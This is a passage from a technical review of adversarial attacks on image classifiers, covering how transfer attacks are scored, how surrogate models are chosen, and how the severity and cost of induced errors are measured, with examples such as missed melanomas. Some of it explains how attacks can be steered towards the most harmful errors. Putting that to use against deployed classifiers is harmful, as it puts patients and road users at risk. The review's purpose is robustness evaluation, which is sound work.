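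| Best possible choice for each image | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

With a randomly chosen surrogate, all three attacks needed more distortion on average than the query-based reference. Even the best single surrogate for a given target scored below 0.5 when the attacker used it for every image. It was the best choice for only about 60% of the images, so an attacker who could choose a surrogate for each image would do somewhat better.

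The second row supports the original objection. Choosing a surrogate by its success rate was slightly worse than choosing one at random, as one would expect if high success often comes from overshooting.

How well attacks transferred also depended heavily on the surrogate. Attacks made on one distilled version of PiT, a vision transformer, transferred well to every target, while those made on DPN68b, a convolutional network, transferred badly to all of them. Attacks usually transferred better between models with similar designs, with scores near 0.7 within the MobileNetV2 and ReXNet families, but those made on ConViT also transferred exceptionally well to the very different Twins models.

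Maho and colleagues' claim that these results "highly mitigate the threat of transferability" is fair for an attacker who picks one surrogate at random. But attacking three random surrogates together raised DI's average score from −0.16 to 0.43, which is about as good as the most carefully chosen single surrogate and requires no information about the target. Transfer attacks have also improved since 2023, and a newer one such as OPS would probably score higher than DI.

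### Estimating the best surrogate

FiT, the method in the fifth row, multiplies two estimates for each candidate surrogate. For the first, the attacker submits 200 unaltered images to the target and compares its outputs with the candidate's. More similar outputs give a higher estimate. For the second, the attacker generates a direction on the candidate and measures how much distortion along that direction is needed to fool the attacker's other models. The estimate is higher when less distortion is needed.

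FiT covers 82% of the distance between a random choice and the best possible one with DI, 67% with TAIG and 79% with DWP. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the second estimate, which requires no queries to the target. Adding the 200 queries raises DI's score only from 0.38 to 0.40.

FiT also helps when the attacker combines surrogates. With DI, its top three choices together scored 0.64, compared with 0.43 for three random surrogates and 0.72 for the best possible three. Against one target, three surrogates chosen by FiT scored 0.56, while an ensemble of 20 random ones scored 0.47. So an attacker with many models gains more from selecting among them than from using them all.

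### Queries and reference attacks

The distortion $d$ is the smallest that fools the target, and an attacker has to query the target to find it. The attacker can start with a range of 0 to 16 levels and halve it with each query. If 8 levels fail, the attacker tries 12, and if 12 succeed, the attacker tries 10. About eight queries locate a boundary to within 0.1 of a level.

Repeatedly halving the search range can miss the smallest distortion that fools the target. Liu and colleagues found that the distortions that fool a target may fall in several separate intervals, so they increased the distortion in steps of 0.1 instead. Suppose a target misclassifies an image at distortions of 3 to 4 levels, classifies it correctly from 4 to 9, and misclassifies it again above 9. Repeated halving would end near 9, while steps of 0.1 would find the smallest distortion, at 3, but take about 30 queries.

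An attacker who can submit only one image has to choose the distortion in advance. The curve overstates this attacker's success because it counts the image in the example as fooled at 5 levels, although the target classifies it correctly there. Maho and colleagues acknowledge that their definition measures transfer in the best case.

Comparing transfer with a query-based attack makes transfer look worse than it is, because the score doesn't account for the number of queries. The three query-based attacks could use a combined 6,000 queries on every image, while a transferred attack with a score of 0 achieves the same distortion with a few. Where repeated submissions would raise suspicion, even a transferred attack with a negative score could be more practical than a query-based one.

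The score also changes with the strength of the query-based reference. If a better query-based attack reduced the query-based total in the three-image example from 21 to 14, surrogate A's score would fall from 0.30 to −0.08, although the transferred attack would be as dangerous as before. Scores from studies with different query-based attacks are therefore not comparable. The white-box reference matters much less. Doubling its total from 1 to 2 would raise A's score only from 0.30 to 0.32.

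The software used to run an attack can also change the reference. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 white-box attacks and found that one attack, APGD, scored 90.9% of the best possible result in its original version but about 26% in a popular library. By default, the library restarted the attack five times and used up the allowed computation before trying small perturbations. Taking the best of several attacks on each image, as Maho and colleagues do, gives some protection against a single bad implementation.

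The same score can correspond to very different distortions. Suppose an ordinary target has average distortions of 0.2 levels for the white-box attack, 9.8 for the query-based attack and 5 for the transferred one. A robust target might have averages of 5, 45 and 25. The transferred attack scores 0.5 on both, but its average distortion is five times as large on the robust target. Maho and colleagues wanted this because they aimed to judge surrogates independently of the target's robustness. A hospital assessing its own classifier would need the distortions in levels as well.

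### Distance and visibility

Measuring distortion by RMSE assumes that two changes of equal RMSE are equally acceptable to the attacker, but one may be much more visible than the other. This could be true of query-based and transferred attacks if they produce different textures.

Maho and colleagues describe the perturbations made with FiT as imperceptible. In one of their examples, a photograph of a tram, the distortion was 7.5 levels with the surrogate FiT chose, 33.3 with a random one and 128.7 with the worst, enough to destroy the image. A distortion of 7.5 levels may well go unnoticed in a busy street scene, but could show as grain on the smooth background of a scan.

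Researchers could keep the same directions but replace RMSE with another measure, such as one restricted to the region of a suspected lesion. They would then need new reference attacks, because an attack designed to minimise L2 distance might do poorly on a different measure.

### Adversarial hypervolume

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, also use an area, but theirs records how a model's confidence falls as the perturbation grows. For each perturbation size $z$, a white-box attack looks for the image with the smallest margin, which is the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any other label. A negative margin, meaning a wrong answer, counts as 0. If $F(z)$ is the smallest margin at size $z$, with sizes rescaled so that the full budget is 1, the adversarial hypervolume is approximately

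$$\mathrm{AH} \approx \int_0^1 F(z)\,dz .$$

If a model's margins at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the budget are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, its hypervolume is their average, 0.25. Another model with margins of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 has a hypervolume of 0.025. An attack at the full budget fools both models, but half the budget is enough to fool the second. Guo and colleagues use ten perturbation sizes and average the result over all test images.

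A higher hypervolume means a more robust model, whereas a higher transfer score means a more effective attack. Hypervolume also involves no surrogate. An equivalent for transfer would measure the target's margin along the surrogate's direction. This measure could be useful where a clinic acts on probabilities as well as labels, since an attack that lowers the probability of melanoma from 0.97 to 0.55 might delay an appointment without changing the diagnosis.

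But a model can score well by being overconfident. If a two-class model's raw scores for an image differ by 1, doubling them raises the margin from 0.46 to 0.76 without changing the prediction. Guo and colleagues found signs of this problem in their own tests on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels. The table compares four adversarially trained ResNet-18 models.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | Hypervolume |
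|---|---|---|
| Earlier defence 1 | 57.7% | 0.364 |
| Earlier defence 2 | 57.1% | 0.429 |
| Guo and colleagues' defence | 54.7% | 0.462 |
| The same, trained without synthetic images | 40.8% | 0.563 |

The two measures rank these models in opposite orders. Removing the synthetic training images lowered the model's accuracy under attack by 14 points but raised its hypervolume, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. They conclude that an evaluation needs both measures. Hypervolume did separate all four models from an undefended model of a different design, which had a hypervolume of 0.061 and 0% accuracy under attack.

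### Medical images and unequal errors

Neither paper includes medical images. Maho and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, and Guo and colleagues used ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The below-zero average for transfer may not apply to hospitals, because it excludes surrogates from the target's design family. An attacker has a good chance of guessing a medical classifier's family, and in Bortsova and colleagues' tests on retinal images and tissue slides, attacks built on matching surrogates did far more damage than those built on mismatched ones.

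Both measures also count all wrong answers equally. In the tram example, the target labelled the image "electric locomotive" with the best surrogate and "jigsaw puzzle" with the worst, and the transfer score counts each as one success at a given distortion. Stopping at the smallest distortion that works may even favour mild errors, since the first boundary an image crosses often leads to a similar class. For instance, a photograph of severe retinopathy might be labelled "moderate" at a much smaller distortion than it would take to get the label "healthy".

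In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, as the distortion of an anemone fish image increased, three ResNet models first misclassified it as "orange". A measure for medical classifiers could look for the smallest distortion that produces a dangerous answer, such as "no referable disease" for an eye that needs treatment. Someone would first have to decide which wrong answers are dangerous.

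## Severity as distance between classes

A classifier with 1,000 classes can mistake one class for another in 999,000 ways, too many for a panel of experts to rate. Most researchers who want to grade errors by severity therefore use an existing tree of classes, such as a biological taxonomy, and assume that confusing distant classes is worse than confusing close ones.

### Height in the tree

Suppose a tree puts spaniels and terriers under "dog", dogs and cats under "mammal", and mammals and fish under "animal". The hierarchical distance $d$ between two classes is the height of their lowest common ancestor, which is the smallest group that contains both. A group's height is the number of steps down to the furthest class below it. A correct answer has a distance of 0, calling a spaniel a terrier has a distance of 1, calling it a Siamese cat 2, and calling it a trout 3.

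The average mistake is the mean distance over the set $E$ of misclassified images:

$$\mathrm{AM} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} d\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

This distance comes from the early ImageNet papers. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) revived it after finding that newer networks made far fewer errors than older ones, but that the errors were about as severe. They warn that height is logarithmic, because the number of classes under an ancestor grows exponentially with its height in the tree.

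Scores from different trees are not comparable, as *Hier-COS* (2025) also notes. The standard network in Bertinetto and colleagues' tests had an average mistake severity of 6.97 on a subset of ImageNet and 2.43 on photographs of plants and animals. The first tree is 13 steps high and the second is 7, so the gap is weak evidence of which errors were worse.

### Ordered grades

Grades of disease form a line, so the natural distance is the number of grades between the right answer and the given one. Linear weights use that number, $|y - \hat{y}|$, and quadratic weights use its square, $(y - \hat{y})^2$. For an eye with grade 4 retinopathy, the weights are:

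| Grade 4 called | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Grade 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Grade 0 | 4 | 16 |

The choice between linear and quadratic weights can decide which of two attacks looks worse. An attack that shifts the predicted grade of twelve eyes by one and an attack that makes a classifier label three grade 4 eyes as grade 0 both total 12 with linear weights. With quadratic weights, the first totals 12 and the second totals 48.

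A tree can't reproduce either scale. If it splits the grades at the referral threshold, with 0 and 1 on one side and 2, 3 and 4 on the other, then mistaking grade 1 for grade 2 has the same distance as mistaking grade 0 for grade 4. The line, however, ignores the threshold, so both sets of weights give 1 to confusing grades 0 and 1, grades 1 and 2, or grades 3 and 4, even though only confusing 1 and 2 changes whether the patient sees a specialist.

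### Attacks that seek near or far errors

Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) applied the average mistake measure to adversarial examples in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*. They used iNaturalist-H, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species arranged in an 8-level tree. The levels run from species through 72 genera, 57 families, 34 orders, 9 classes, 4 phyla and 3 kingdoms to a single root. Confusing two species in the same genus counts as a distance of 1, and confusing a plant with an animal counts as a distance of 7.

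An ordinary attack lowers the score of the correct label relative to all the others. Their three attacks change which labels the correct one competes with. If $z_j$ is the network's raw score for label $j$, the first two attacks maximise

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}}$$

with different sets $S$:

- The near-error attack includes only labels within a distance $h$ of the correct one.
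- The far-error attack includes the correct label and only those at a distance of $h$ or more.
- The level attack replaces single labels with whole groups at height $h$, such as genera or kingdoms. It gives each group the highest score of any species in it, then tries to push the image out of its group.

The table shows results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 4 levels out of 255. Jeanneret and colleagues attacked only the images that the network had classified correctly, but their average mistake also includes the network's errors on unaltered images. Subtracting those errors gives the approximate figures in the last column.

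| Attack | Accuracy | Average mistake, all errors | Average mistake, new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 3.21 | – |
| Ordinary iterative attack | 12.3% | 3.20 | 3.2 |
| Near errors, same genus | 14.6% | 2.98 | 2.0 |
| Far errors, different phylum | 18.4% | 3.33 | 4.0 |
| Level attack on genus | 15.1% | 3.38 | 4.1 |
| Level attack on kingdom | 23.1% | 3.36 | 4.6 |

Severity and success pulled against each other. The attack on the kingdom caused the most distant new errors but fooled the network on only 8% of all images, compared with 19% for the ordinary attack. The old errors hide most of this in the third column, where the attacks differ by 0.4 at most. In the last column they differ by 2.6. (Jeanneret and colleagues also plotted new errors separately, and found that the level attacks exceeded the ordinary attack by 0.86 to 1.67.)

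They also proposed a defence that trains the network from the top of the tree down, first to tell kingdoms apart, then phyla, and so on to species. Each new group starts with a copy of its parent's parameters, and adversarial training continues throughout. In their summary, they report that this raised accuracy under attack by an average of 1.85 points and cut the average mistake by 0.17. Their breakdown by attack lists accuracy gains of 1.45, 1.72 and 1.91 points, which average slightly less than 1.85.

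The drop in severity probably comes mostly from milder mistakes on unaltered images and owes little to better resistance to attack. For the network in the table, the new training lowered the average severity of mistakes on unaltered images from 3.21 to 3.04. With those mistakes subtracted, the new mistakes caused by the ordinary attack averaged about 3.1 instead of 3.2, and those caused by the attack on the kingdom averaged about 4.7 instead of 4.6.

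### Errors that leave the group

A simpler measure is whether the wrong answer falls outside the correct answer's broad group. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) calls adversarial examples that cause such errors hierarchical. The paper uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 classes in 20 groups of five.

Ordinary attacks understate this danger because they count any wrong label as a success, even one in the right group. On a normally trained ResNet-50, an ordinary attack cut accuracy from 73% to almost zero, but 25% of the answers still belonged to the right group. Ma and colleagues then targeted each class outside the group in turn, stopping when an attack worked. This reduced the share of answers in the right group to 0%. For an adversarially trained network, the share fell from about 38% to 25%.

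The paper's defence uses one network to choose the group and twenty others to choose the class within it. It was much less effective than the paper suggests. Against the strongest attack, it kept 24.4% of the 1,000 test images in the right group, compared with 24.0% for a single network, a difference of four images. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 59% to 49%.

Trying every class is slow, so *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2022) instead uses a single attack that lowers the scores of all classes in the correct group at once. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, trying every class took 170 minutes and left 25.4% of answers in the right group. The single attack took about a minute and left 26.3%.

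Later work has applied groups to other kinds of model. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) attacks ImageNet classifiers that first choose one of eight broad groups. In one example, it changes the answer for a car from "vehicle" to "clothes" by increasing the influence of the person inside. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses groups in a defence. When noise makes a model's answer change between "rider" and "person", the method guarantees the answer "human", which a self-driving car could often act on, instead of giving no answer.

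### Averaging over errors only

Adding mild errors improves the average mistake, which is a serious fault in the measure. Suppose model A misclassifies 10 images out of 100, each at a distance of 3. Model B makes the same 10 errors and 30 more at a distance of 1, so its average is 1.5 while model A's is 3.

| | Errors | Total distance | Average over errors | Average over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
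| Model A | 10 | 30 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Model B is worse on 30 images and better on none, but its average mistake is half as large. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, showed that this happens whenever the extra errors are milder on average than the existing ones. They found that two methods for making milder mistakes had mostly just added mild ones. Their remedy was an older measure from ImageNet that divides by all $N$ images:

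$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) = \text{error rate} \times \mathrm{AM}$$

Average severity over mistakes and average severity over all images can rank methods differently on real data. On iNaturalist-H, Bertinetto and colleagues compared ordinary training with an earlier method that arranges classes by similarity. The earlier method's mistakes were less severe on average (2.11 against 2.43), but it misclassified 60% of the images instead of 44%, so its average over all images was higher (1.27 against 1.07).

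Dividing by all images also has a drawback. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) argues that the result favours whichever model makes fewer errors, so it hardly measures severity. Bertinetto and colleagues found that it rose almost linearly with the error rate, and the organisers of the ImageNet competition dropped it for a similar reason. It is sensible to report it with the error rate, because readers can then divide it by that rate to get the average severity of a mistake. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) reports all three figures.

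For attacks, the fault has the opposite effect, and an attack that rarely succeeds can look the most dangerous. In Jeanneret and colleagues' results, the attack on the kingdom causes more severe mistakes on average than the ordinary attack. Over all images, however, it added only about 0.38 to the distance, while the ordinary attack added 0.60. The attack on the genus added the most, about 0.67, because its mistakes were more severe than the ordinary attack's and it succeeded almost as often.

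*Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (Abreu, Vaska and Helus, 2022) reports that an adversarially trained network made more severe mistakes on CIFAR-100 than a normally trained one, even on strongly perturbed images. A network trained first on attacks aimed at similar classes and then on ordinary images made milder mistakes on the strongly perturbed images. This comparison has the same problem, because it averages severity over errors only, and adversarial training is meant to reduce the number of errors. A network that resists easy attacks but fails on hard ones could make worse mistakes on average and still do less harm, because it makes fewer of them.

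### When a near error kills

All of this assumes that confusing two near classes is a mild error. The papers use examples that fit this assumption, such as Kumano and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that mistakes a cat for a sign setting a minimum speed of 120 km/h. In medicine, however, confusing two near classes can be a serious error.

A melanoma and a harmless mole both arise from melanocytes, the skin's pigment cells. Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that rarely spreads, arises from other cells. A tree that groups skin lesions by cell of origin therefore puts melanoma next to the mole, while a tree that groups them by malignancy puts it next to the other cancer:

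| Melanoma called | Distance, by cell of origin | Distance, by malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless mole | 1 | 2 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 2 | 1 |

If severity is measured by cell of origin, mistaking a melanoma for a benign mole is a milder error than mistaking it for a basal cell carcinoma, because melanomas and moles both arise from melanocytes. But a patient diagnosed with a mole would be sent home with an untreated melanoma, whereas a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma would at least lead to a biopsy or surgery, which would probably reveal the mistake.

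Distance between classes can also misrepresent severity for road signs. The 30 km/h and 80 km/h speed limit signs belong to the same small group and differ by one digit, but a car that mistakes the 30 sign for the 80 sign could drive past a school at 80 km/h. If it mistook the 30 sign for a "children crossing" sign, which belongs to the group of warnings, it would probably slow down anyway.

Such cases are likely to be common under attack, because attacks usually need the least distortion to reach similar-looking classes, which are often close together in a taxonomy.

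One answer is to build the tree by grouping classes according to the consequences of confusing them. Ma and colleagues allow for custom groups, and Kumano and colleagues mention dangerousness as a possible basis for them. Training a network to follow such a tree may be difficult, since Bertinetto and colleagues found that their methods did much worse with a randomly rearranged tree than with one that reflected appearance. The tree can still be used for measurement.

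Distances in a tree are symmetric, even when the tree is based on danger, so calling a melanoma a mole gets the same distance as calling a mole a melanoma. A cost matrix can give the two errors different values. In a two-class task, such as the ones Finlayson and colleagues attacked, every error has a distance of 1, so the average distance of the errors adds no information beyond the success rate.

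### Distance in transferred attacks

The attacks by Jeanneret, Ma, Kumano and their colleagues were all white-box. The best evidence on transfer comes from Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, who used groups of classes but didn't calculate an average distance. They started with 19,025 ImageNet photographs that all seven of their models classified correctly, and collected 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a model other than the surrogate. The table shows how often the wrong class was in the same group as the correct one, and how often a randomly chosen wrong class would be.

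| Original group | Classes in group | Stayed in group | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and their relatives | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Cats and their relatives | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

Overall, 71% of the wrong answers were among the model's five most probable labels for the unaltered photograph, so most of these transferred attacks caused a mistake the target model was already close to making. One of the two attacks had a perturbation budget of 38 levels, so even large changes to the images mostly caused confusion with nearby classes. If an attack succeeded on 80% of dog images, only about 12% of all the dog images would be labeled as something other than a dog.

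Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, define a successful attack using a similar idea. They generate images from written descriptions instead of altering existing ones, and use a taxonomy of labels to decide whether the target's answer differs enough from the description to count as an error. Nobody appears to have reported tree distances or ordinal weights for transferred attacks on medical images.

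Doing so would need no new attack, because the distances depend only on the target's answers. With $f_t$ as the target, the distance that the attack adds per image is

$$\Delta \bar{d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[d\big(y_i, f_t(x_i^*)\big) - d\big(y_i, f_t(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The second term removes the errors that the target made before the attack. Suppose a target correctly grades 100 eyes with grade 4 retinopathy. Adversarial examples made on one surrogate cause it to classify 40 of the eyes as grade 3, and examples made on another cause it to classify 15 as grade 0. The success rates are 40% and 15%, but the added distances are 0.40 and 0.60 with linear weights, and 0.40 and 2.40 with quadratic weights.

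The surrogate's wrong answer can't be used in place of the target's. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) found in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that a transferred example tends to cause the same mistake on both models, but that different mistakes occur even between similar models, whatever the size of the perturbation. An attack that makes the surrogate classify a grade 4 image as grade 0 might only make the target classify it as grade 3.

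Far errors may also transfer less often than near ones. An attack aimed at far errors is partly a targeted attack, since only some of the wrong labels count as success, and Liu and colleagues' targeted examples rarely transferred unless they were made on an ensemble. A test of severe errors should therefore include examples made on an ensemble of surrogates as well as on single surrogates.

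## Severity as the cost of an error

A cost matrix assigns a harm value to each pair of true and predicted classes. Unlike the distance between two classes in a tree, this value can change when the true and predicted classes are swapped.

Write $C(y, \hat{y})$ for the cost of answering $\hat{y}$ when the right answer is $y$, with a cost of 0 for correct answers. The expected cost of a transferred attack is the average amount by which it raises the cost of the target's answers:

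$$\Delta\bar{C} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[C\big(y_i, f_t(x_i^*)\big) - C\big(y_i, f_t(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

This is ordinary expected cost applied to transfer. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) had already scored attacks by their average cost and tested examples made on one network against two others. The formula here adds only the second term, which subtracts the cost of old errors.

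If every error costs 1, $\Delta\bar{C}$ is the rise in the target's error rate. If the test includes only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, $\Delta\bar{C}$ is the success rate multiplied by the average cost of a success.

### A ranking that turns on one judgement

Suppose a target correctly classifies 100 skin images. Attack A then causes 30 false alarms at a cost of 1 each, and attack B causes 5 missed cancers at a cost of $r$ each. The success rates are 30% and 5%, but the expected costs depend on $r$:

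| Cost of a missed cancer, $r$ | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 5.00 |

Attack B is worse whenever a missed cancer is more than 6 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who can't say whether the right figure is 10 or 100 can still rank these two attacks, so it helps to report the break-even ratio. If one attack adds $a_1$ false alarms and $m_1$ missed cancers, and another adds $a_2$ and $m_2$, the ratio is

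$$r^* = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{m_2 - m_1}.$$

If one attack causes more of both errors, it is worse at any cost ratio and nobody has to choose one.

With three or more classes, the matrix needs more judgements. In Gabriel and Yusuf's chest X-ray audit, the attack made the classifier call 13 of 50 COVID patients "other pneumonia" and one "healthy", and added 18 false alarms among 50 healthy patients. An invented cost matrix for these patients might be:

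| True class | Called COVID | Called other pneumonia | Called healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Healthy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The COVID errors then cost 13 × 5 + 20 = 85 and the extra false alarms cost 18, for an added cost of 1.03 per patient. Sending the one COVID patient home costs more than all 18 extra false alarms. But if the hospital doesn't isolate patients with other kinds of pneumonia, it might also set the cost of mistaking COVID for one of them at 20, which would raise the added cost to 2.98 per patient.

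The cost of an error also depends on who bears it. In the insurance fraud that Finlayson and colleagues describe, each false alarm benefits the dermatologist and harms the patient. A matrix of the attacker's gains helps predict which errors an attacker will try to cause, while a matrix of harms to patients measures how bad those errors would be.

### Attacks that maximise cost

A classifier can use the cost matrix to choose the label with the lowest expected cost rather than the most probable one. The expected cost of label $k$ is $\sum_j C(j,k)\,p_j$. With two classes, this only moves the decision threshold. If a missed melanoma costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, the classifier should report melanoma whenever its probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. An attacker who wants to hide a melanoma then has to push its probability below 9% instead of 50%, while one who wants a false alarm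 only has to raise it above 9%.

Hartnett and colleagues tested both kinds of classifier on ImageNet, with 100 randomly chosen classes marked "sensitive" and the other 900 "insensitive". They set the cost of labelling a sensitive image as insensitive at 200, and the reverse at 5. Confusing two sensitive classes cost 2, and confusing two insensitive ones cost 1. They attacked an adversarially trained network in three ways, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels. Two attacks pushed each image towards a wrong label, chosen either at random or for having the highest cost. The third, called maxi-min, raised the lowest expected cost the classifier could achieve with any answer.

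| Attack | Accuracy, most probable label | Average cost | Accuracy, lowest-cost label | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Random label | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Costliest label | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Maxi-min | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

Maxi-min has the lowest success rate of the three attacks but raises the average cost by far the most, adding 7.47 when the network gives its most probable label, compared with 1.97 for random labels. These figures imply that it raised the share of sensitive images labelled as insensitive from about 30% to about 65%. With these costs, the attack works best when only about 2% of the probability is on sensitive classes, so it pushes sensitive images towards insensitive labels.

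Targeting the label with the highest cost gained almost nothing extra. For a sensitive image, 900 of the 999 wrong labels have a cost of 200, so choosing one at random is nearly as effective.

These are white-box results, but Hartnett and colleagues describe the results on the other two networks as qualitatively similar. As a defence, choosing answers by cost reduced the cost that maxi-min added from 7.47 to 1.12, though it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7 points. The size of all these effects depends on the figure of 200, and Hartnett and colleagues say they chose their costs mostly arbitrarily.

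### Guarantees that take cost into account

A classifier whose errors have a low cost under known attacks may still make costly errors under a new one. Some defences therefore come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the model's answer. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) introduced certificates for neural networks that cover only costly errors.

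For each image and each wrong label, the method calculates a lower bound on how much the correct label's score exceeds the wrong label's, across every perturbation within the budget. If the bound is positive, no attack within the budget can produce that wrong label. An image counts as certified if the bound is positive for every wrong label with a cost above zero. Ignoring zero-cost labels makes certification easier.

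When the costs differ, Zhang and Evans add up the costs of all the labels that the method can't rule out:

$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \neq y_i} C(y_i, j)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\text{label } j \text{ not ruled out for image } i\big]$$

Here $N$ counts only images from classes with at least one costly error. One of their tests used handwritten digits and modelled a cheque forger who wants to make numbers larger. The cost of turning a digit into a larger one was the square of the difference, and the cost of turning it into a smaller one was zero. Training with these costs reduced the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947, while the error rate on unaltered digits rose only slightly, from 3.39% to 3.47%.

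Robust cost overstates the harm a single attack can do. If the method can't rule out attacks that turn a 6 into a 7, an 8 or a 9, the image adds 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 to the total, but the model outputs only one label, so a single attack on that image can add at most 9. Some of those changes may also be impossible, because failing to prove that a model is safe doesn't mean that an attack exists.

The guarantees were strongest for specific errors. With ordinary robust training, the method couldn't rule out an attack that made the classifier read a 4 as a 9 for 10.08% of the 4s. Training against that error alone reduced the figure to 1.02%. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs are toy datasets, where errors have no obvious real costs, and that the method works only for small networks.

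### Randomized smoothing on skin lesions

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended these guarantees to larger networks and medical images. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a large lead, a small perturbation can't overturn it. The guarantee holds for any perturbation with an L2 distance below

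$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability of the most common answer under noise, $p_B$ is that of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The cost-sensitive certified radius uses the same formula, but $p_B$ is the highest probability among the wrong labels that have a cost.

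Suppose a classifier labels noisy copies of a melanoma as melanoma 60% of the time, as basal cell carcinoma 35% of the time and as a harmless mole 5% of the time. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the ordinary radius is 0.16. If only the mole answer counts as a harmful error, because either cancer diagnosis would lead to treatment, the radius is 0.47. The second guarantee covers perturbations about three times as large for the same model.

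In a two-class task the two radii are equal, because there is only one wrong label. Xin and colleagues' medical test was a two-class task that classified skin lesions from the HAM10k dataset as benign or malignant, with a missed malignancy assigned 10 times the cost of a false alarm. Any improvement therefore came from their training method, which is designed to increase the model's radius on costly errors. The table compares it with three standard methods. The certified share is the share of costly cases with a guarantee up to an L2 distance of 0.5.

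| Training method | Accuracy | Malignant lesions found | Certified share | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 82.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 1.56 |
| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.66 |
| MACER | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% | 1.41 |
| Xin and colleagues' method | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% | 1.17 |

Accuracy barely distinguishes a model that finds 41.3% of malignant lesions from one that finds almost none. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 17% of the lesions are malignant, so a model that called every lesion benign would be about 83% accurate. Xin and colleagues note that the surplus of benign images biases many of the models towards calling lesions benign.

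(They also report that a standard classifier had 3.4% precision and 39.3% recall. With 17% malignant lesions, that would require more positive answers than there are images, so the two figures are probably the wrong way round.)

A model that ignored the image and called every lesion malignant would cost about 0.83 per image, and no attack could change its answer. The best model's robust cost is higher, at 1.17, and its recall and precision imply a cost of about 1.06 even without an attack. Either a ratio of 10 is too high for this use or the model is not yet good enough to help. Similarly, under the matrix that Hartnett and colleagues used, naming the same sensitive class for every ImageNet image would cost about 4.7, less than the 6.47 for an unattacked network giving its most probable label. Studies that report expected cost should include a constant answer as a baseline.

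### Why the guarantee covers transfer

A certificate applies to every altered image within its radius, including transferred adversarial examples, regardless of the surrogate, attack algorithm or number of queries used to find them. The robust cost at a given perturbation size is therefore an upper limit on the target's average cost under any transferred attack of that size, at the statistical confidence of the smoothing estimate.

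Such a limit can't show which surrogates are dangerous, and current limits cover only tiny perturbations. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 0.5 on a 224 by 224 colour image is an RMSE of 0.33 levels out of 255. Changing every value by 2 levels would produce about six times the distance the guarantee covers. On a 32 by 32 colour image, the same L2 distance allows an RMSE of 2.3 levels, which is one reason certificates look stronger on small images.

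### Where the numbers come from

Researchers who need a cost matrix have mostly made one up. Xin and colleagues used a ratio of 10 for malignant lesions. *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives 100 as an illustration for diagnosing a cancer patient as healthy. Hartnett and colleagues asked whether a missed tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and said the answer depends on the application. If attack B in the earlier example caused one missed cancer instead of five, the break-even ratio would be 30, so the choice between 10 and 100 would determine which attack was worse.

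Three recent medical studies asked clinicians to rate harm. Their ratings show how severity might be scored and how much the scores can vary, though none of the studies tested a dedicated image classifier.

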